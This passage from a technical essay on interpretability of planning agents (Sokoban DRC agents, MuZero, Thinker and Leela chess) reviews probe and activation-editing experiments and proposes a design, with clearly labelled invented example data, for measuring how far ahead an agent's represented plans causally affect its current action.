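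*PRISM* (2026) uses probes to predict an agent's current action from its current latent state and the one 1, 5 or 25 steps later. Their accuracy falls as the gap grows. Because the later state has already occurred, this curve measures how well the probes can reconstruct a past action. It doesn't measure what the agent has planned, though it could easily be mistaken for a planning horizon.

An agent's foresight can extend beyond its rollout depth. MuZero's value estimates cover rewards beyond the last state in its search tree. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du et al., 2026) describes an agent that rolls out only five steps at a time but reaches goals 75 steps away in 82.5% of attempts, averaged over four tasks. The agent receives a picture of the goal and plans again after each rollout. If a probe found a horizon longer than five steps in such an agent, the result could still be correct.

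### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have varied an agent's rollout depth and checked whether the decodable horizon changes with it. Thinker would be a good subject because the network that chooses its real actions receives a summary of the search, so its activations could contain the result. The experiment could work like this:

1. Train separate Thinker agents on the same Sokoban levels with depth caps of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, each with enough imaginary actions to reach its cap. Train another agent with no imaginary actions at all.
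2. At each real step, record how deep the rollouts went, since an agent may stop short of its cap.
3. Just before each real action, probe the activations of the network that chooses it. Predict the agent's action at every distance from 1 to 40 steps.
4. Plot each probe's lead over a raw-board baseline, and compare the curves with that of the agent that can't roll out.

Time-indexed labels are the right choice here because rollout depth is measured in time steps, and place-indexed labels can make a short plan appear to have a long horizon.

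If the method works, each agent's probe accuracy should fall towards that of the agent without rollouts at about the depth its rollouts reach. If all the accuracy curves look the same, the probes are probably detecting the agents' habits or the layout of the walls. A curve that falls much too early could mean that the agent ignores its deepest predictions, or that a linear probe can't decode them. Giving a predictor the rollouts, as Chung and colleagues did, would help distinguish these two explanations. If the rollouts predict the agent's actions well at distances where its activations don't, the probe is missing part of a plan that the agent follows.

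Researchers can check the method on MuZero without retraining the agent. MuZero's encoder runs before the search, so its output for a given board is the same at any search depth. A researcher could limit the search to different depths, record the agent's moves each time, and train one probe on the encoder's output and another predictor on the preferred rollout. Whatever the encoder probe can predict was available before the search. If the rollout adds correct predictions only up to the depth limit, those additional steps come from the search.

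## Testing whether the agent acts on the decoded future

A probe can predict an agent's distant moves from its activations even if the agent ignores that information when it acts. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different future, then count how often the agent's behaviour changes to match. Two groups have done this with Sokoban agents, but mostly for events close to the present. Their results show that the agents act on their plans, but are much weaker evidence of how far the causal horizon extends.

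### Why a network might store a future it doesn't use

The DRC agent might represent distant moves to estimate its future reward, without using them to choose its actions. It produces this estimate alongside its action scores, and training uses it to judge how well the agent is doing. Each step reduces the reward, so a good estimate requires a rough count of the steps left. Taufeeque and colleagues recovered the estimate almost perfectly from the activations with a linear probe (R² of at least 0.977). They think the probe does this indirectly, by counting the squares that the agent has yet to step on. A network could therefore store a 50-step route to estimate its reward and still pick each move by a simpler rule, and a probe for future moves would be just as accurate as if the network used the route to choose its moves.

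### The smallest edit that changes the reading

Let h be the activations at a square and p a linear probe's weights for the answer UP, which then has the score h · p. To make the probe read UP there, a researcher has to raise this score to some chosen level α. Many edits would do this, and Taufeeque and colleagues use the smallest:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / |p|²

Here |p|² is the sum of the squared weights. The edit moves h only along p, because any movement at right angles to p would make the edit larger without changing the score. If the score is already above α, the edit leaves h unchanged.

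Suppose there are only two activations, h = (2, −1), and the weights for UP are p = (3, 4). The score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. To raise it to α = 12, the formula adds (12 − 2)/25 = 0.4 times p, which is (1.2, 1.6). The new activations are (3.2, 0.6), and their score is 9.6 + 2.4 = 12. This edit has length 2. Reaching 12 by changing only the second activation would take an edit of length 2.5.

The probe picks the highest score, so the other answers matter too. If the weights for LEFT are (4, −3), its score is 11 both before and after the edit, and UP wins by a single point. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also set the scores of the other answers to 0. In the example, that means subtracting 11/25 = 0.44 times (4, −3), which gives (1.44, 1.92). UP now scores 12 and LEFT scores 0. (The second edit leaves the first intact only because these two lists of weights are at right angles. Otherwise the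 researcher has to solve for all the scores together.)

Bush and colleagues use a simpler edit, h′ = h + p. In the example, this gives h′ = (5, 3) and a score of 27 for UP. The edit always raises the score by |p|², so it can overshoot on one square and fall short on another. Taufeeque and colleagues report that only their more precise edit produces visible effects on hard levels.

The level α needs tuning because the agent keeps to its original plan if α is too low and starts to act randomly if it is too high. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best for each probe, so their success rates are for well-tuned edits.

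### How often the agent follows an edit

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations of their DRC(3,3) agent on hard levels using four of their probes:

| Probe | F1 | Edits followed, average | Edits followed, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

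The average counts every attempted edit separately. For the best case, the researchers try all three other directions in which a box could move and count a success if the agent follows any of them without an obvious deadlock. They added this measure because the agent seemed to ignore edits that would lose the level, such as pushing a box against a wall that the box would later have to leave. Ignoring such an edit lowers the average, but it may be a sign that the agent is considering later steps.

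The best case is generous, however, because it allows three attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would succeed 1 − 0.507³ = 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 20% for agent directions, 16% for the next box and 13% for the next target, which are almost exactly the reported best-case figures. The extra attempts alone could explain why the best-case rates are higher. It would be clearer to use a solver to find the edits that leave the level solvable, and report how often the agent follows each one.

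F1 is a poor predictor of these success rates. The probes for agent directions and for the next box both have an F1 above 70%, but the agent rarely follows edits made with them. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the agent prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. In one level with two equally good paths, the agent normally walks three steps right, comes back and goes left, but an agent-direction edit on the first step was enough to commit it to either path. In levels with many possible paths, box-direction edits guided it better.

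These edits changed only the square where the box, target or agent currently was, so the 82.5% concerns what happens next at that square. The 50-step result comes from a separate test without edits. Together, the two results don't show that a push 50 steps away affects what the agent does now.

Editing a single square also leaves the rest of the map unchanged, so the network receives contradictory information. In a nearly empty level, the researchers edited the box directions for the first four steps, and the agent followed them. When the edits stopped, the agent worked out a simpler route and took it, so the edits had changed four moves without replacing the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the contradictions may explain this, along with the edits that failed because of deadlocks.

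### Redirecting a whole route

Bush and colleagues came closer to testing distant events by editing many squares at once. They built 200 levels of each of two types, from 25 designs that they reflected and rotated. In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short option, and the researchers tried to make it take the long one with two kinds of edit:

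- On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for NEVER at every step.
- On the first square of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it, until the agent had made that move.

They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained, random probes.

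| Layer edited | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits also sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, except for box routes in layer 3. They probably disturb the short route enough to make it less attractive. Their success varied widely among the five random probes. For agent routes in layer 3, the standard deviation was 38 percentage points, so at least one of the five must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. The trained probes did much better in most cases, but their lead for box routes in layer 1 was only 25 points.

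The decoded plans are better evidence than the success rates that these edits changed the agent's plan. Four steps into the edited episodes that Bush and colleagues show, the network had continued the long route from the first arrow, and the probe's map contained the rest of that route, including squares they had not edited.

The experiment still doesn't isolate distant events, because the researchers edited the fork between the two routes along with everything beyond it. Blocking the first square of the short route might have been enough. When they left out the NEVER edits, the success rate fell much further for agent routes than for box routes. They infer that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares.

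The success rates for agent routes are also far above the 7.1% that Taufeeque and colleagues found for single agent directions. The two studies used different agents and different tests. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a choice between two routes that both worked, and kept blocking one of them throughout the episode. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's direction at single squares of hard levels, where the agent often had good reason to go a particular way. A low success rate can therefore result from a demanding test as well as from a weak causal link.

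Another experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closest to measuring a causal horizon. It used the 200 corridor levels described earlier, where the agent fails without thinking time because it pushes the near box into the entrance. In one version, the researchers edited the entrance square so that the map showed the agent walking through it into the corridor, and left the box's own square alone. This tests whether changing a later event on the map changes the agent's present push.

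In layer 2, the entrance edit was highly successful at getting the agent to solve these levels, while editing the box's own direction worked no better than random edits. In layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the entrance edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned moves in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. If so, an edit in layer 3 comes too late to trigger that check. But the entrance is right next to the box, so the edited event was probably only a few steps away.

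### Clearing and editing the path channels

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the stored plan without a probe. In the experiment described earlier, they erased the state that the 59 path channels carry from one step to the next, and the solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

Part of this difference could arise because there are more path channels, so the researchers also cleared random sets of 37 path channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as when they cleared the other channels.

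The agent therefore needs its stored plan to solve many levels. But this test removes the next push along with the distant ones, so we can't tell from it which part of the plan the agent needed. An agent might also store a distant push and use it only when that push is due. Clearing the store would then lower the solve rate even if the causal horizon were one step. Researchers could narrow this down by clearing only the seven long-term box channels and checking whether the agent's next action changes.

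Taufeeque and colleagues also edited path channels directly to change the agent's next action. On the best-case measure, editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box-direction probe. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with the probe. They explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the future move.

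Suppose, for example, that two channels always rise and fall together, but the network uses only the first to choose its moves. A probe might give each a weight of 1. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 10 then adds 5 to each channel, so the edit is weakened because only half of the change goes to the channel the network uses. The probe still predicts as well as one that reads only the first channel, because the two channels carry the same information.

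For boxes, the difference between channels (86.3 ± 2.1) and probe (82.5 ± 2.5) is small compared with its uncertainty, so this explanation matters mainly for the agent's movements. Even 53.2% is probably too low, because the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included the other cases. The 7.1% for probe edits is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores its own planned path.

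The highest success rates, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from editing two groups of channels that represent only the agent's next action. An edit can therefore control behaviour almost perfectly without providing evidence about whether the agent plans more than one step ahead.

Another of their edits shows distant information affecting nearer parts of the plan. In one 20 × 20 level, the researchers took the negative signal that normally erases a blocked route and made it positive at the wall. The network kept the blocked route and tried to continue it through the wall. They repeated the edit at suitable moments in 512 levels, and it stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. A causal horizon depends on such influence reaching back to the present action, but the researchers measured it only between neighbouring squares.

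### When look-ahead works but another preference wins

An agent can also represent the right future, use it to support the right move, and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found this in Leela's network. To see which move the network would choose after each layer, they switched off all later layers and fed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In the 8,648 puzzles mentioned earlier, at least one intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output did not.

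The researchers checked whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles by repeating the tests of Jenner and colleagues. It seemed to be intact. Their probe's 79% accuracy on the third ply, mentioned earlier, is one sign of this, and two causal tests agree:

- Patching the third ply's landing square had an unusually large effect on the winning move's log odds in the middle and late layers. The pattern matched that in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.
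- Zeroing the single weight through which head L12H12 passes information from the third ply's square to the first's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, this did more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

In one of the puzzles, zeroing that weight reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead supported the winning move, but not strongly enough for the network to play it.

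Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. In 63%, the winning move still ranked first until the last sublayer of the last layer. They then edited layer 13 so that the network emphasized reducing the opponent's threats less, which recovered 71.7% of the puzzles.

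This recovery supports the idea that the network prefers safe moves, but it is less clear that look-ahead had already found the answer and the edit let the network choose it. An edit that makes the network more aggressive would help it choose sacrifices whether or not look-ahead had found them. In a broader set of puzzles, the network with the same edit also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. The probe and patching results are better evidence that the network was looking ahead.

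These puzzles affect how researchers should define a causal horizon. If they count any change in the log odds of a move, the third ply lies within the network's causal horizon even in these puzzles. If they count only changes that make the network play a different move, the third ply usually lies outside it, because the network wasn't going to play the winning move anyway. Reporting both measures would show where a represented future has some influence on the action and where it determines the action.

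### A design for measuring the causal horizon

To measure a causal horizon, a researcher would edit an event k steps ahead, leave the nearer events unchanged, and plot the effect on the current action against k. No one appears to have published such a curve for a Sokoban agent. In chess, the nearest equivalent is Cruz's patching of successive plies.

The choice of levels is important because most distant events have no bearing on the present action. If the agent should push one box first whichever way it later pushes another, changing the later push will have no effect even on a perfect planner. Corridor levels avoid this problem, since the right first push depends on the agent's need to walk through the corridor later. The experiment could extend the entrance edit used by Bush and colleagues:

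1. Choose long corridors where the agent blocks the entrance if it has no thinking time.
2. Take a correct solution for each level and count the steps, k, until the agent enters each corridor square.
3. Edit one corridor square so that the probe reads that the agent will walk through it towards the far box.
4. Keep the edit in place for a fixed number of ticks, then let the agent act and record whether it pushes the near box out of the way.
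5. Start again with a square deeper in the corridor.

The researcher doesn't edit the nearer events, but the network must be free to change them. The network extends a route from square to square, so freezing the squares between the edited one and the agent could keep the edit from affecting the agent's next move.

The edit also needs time to spread. At one square per convolution, DRC(3,3) needs at least two environment steps to extend a route by 14 squares. The agent should therefore have a few thinking steps before it moves. Thinking steps also help the agent solve the level without any edit, but it needed three of them to solve half of the levels with the longest corridors, so with one or two, the edit could still change the result.

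Every edit needs a control with the same number of thinking steps. One control is a random edit of the same size at the same square, since random edits changed the agent's route surprisingly often in the earlier experiments. Another is a real edit at an equally distant square that has no bearing on the first push. The effect at each distance is then

E(k) = P(correct push after the real edit) − P(correct push after the control edit)

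The causal horizon is the largest k at which E(k) still reaches a chosen margin, provided that every shorter distance tested reaches it too. With these invented results and a margin of 0.20, it would be 9 steps:

| Steps ahead, k (invented data) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct push, real edit | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Correct push, control edit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
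| Effect, E(k) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A small effect at 12 steps could mean that the agent doesn't use such distant events, or that the edit failed. The researcher can distinguish these by decoding the map after every tick. If the decoded route extends from the edited square back to the entrance and the agent still blocks the corridor, the agent has the plan but isn't acting on it. If the route never extends, the edit probably failed, and the result is weak evidence about the horizon.

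Activation patching would be a useful check because it uses activations that the network itself produced. The researcher could make a second version of each level without the far box and its target, so that pushing the near box straight onto its target is correct. If the agent had planned correctly in the original level, copying in activations from the far end of the second version should make it go back to blocking the entrance.

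A corridor on an 8 × 8 board is too short to test an event 50 steps away. To test one, a researcher could use a solver to search the hard levels for states where a push is a mistake only because it prevents another push about 50 steps later. Such states may be rare, but in them an edit to the 50th step ought to change the agent's current action.
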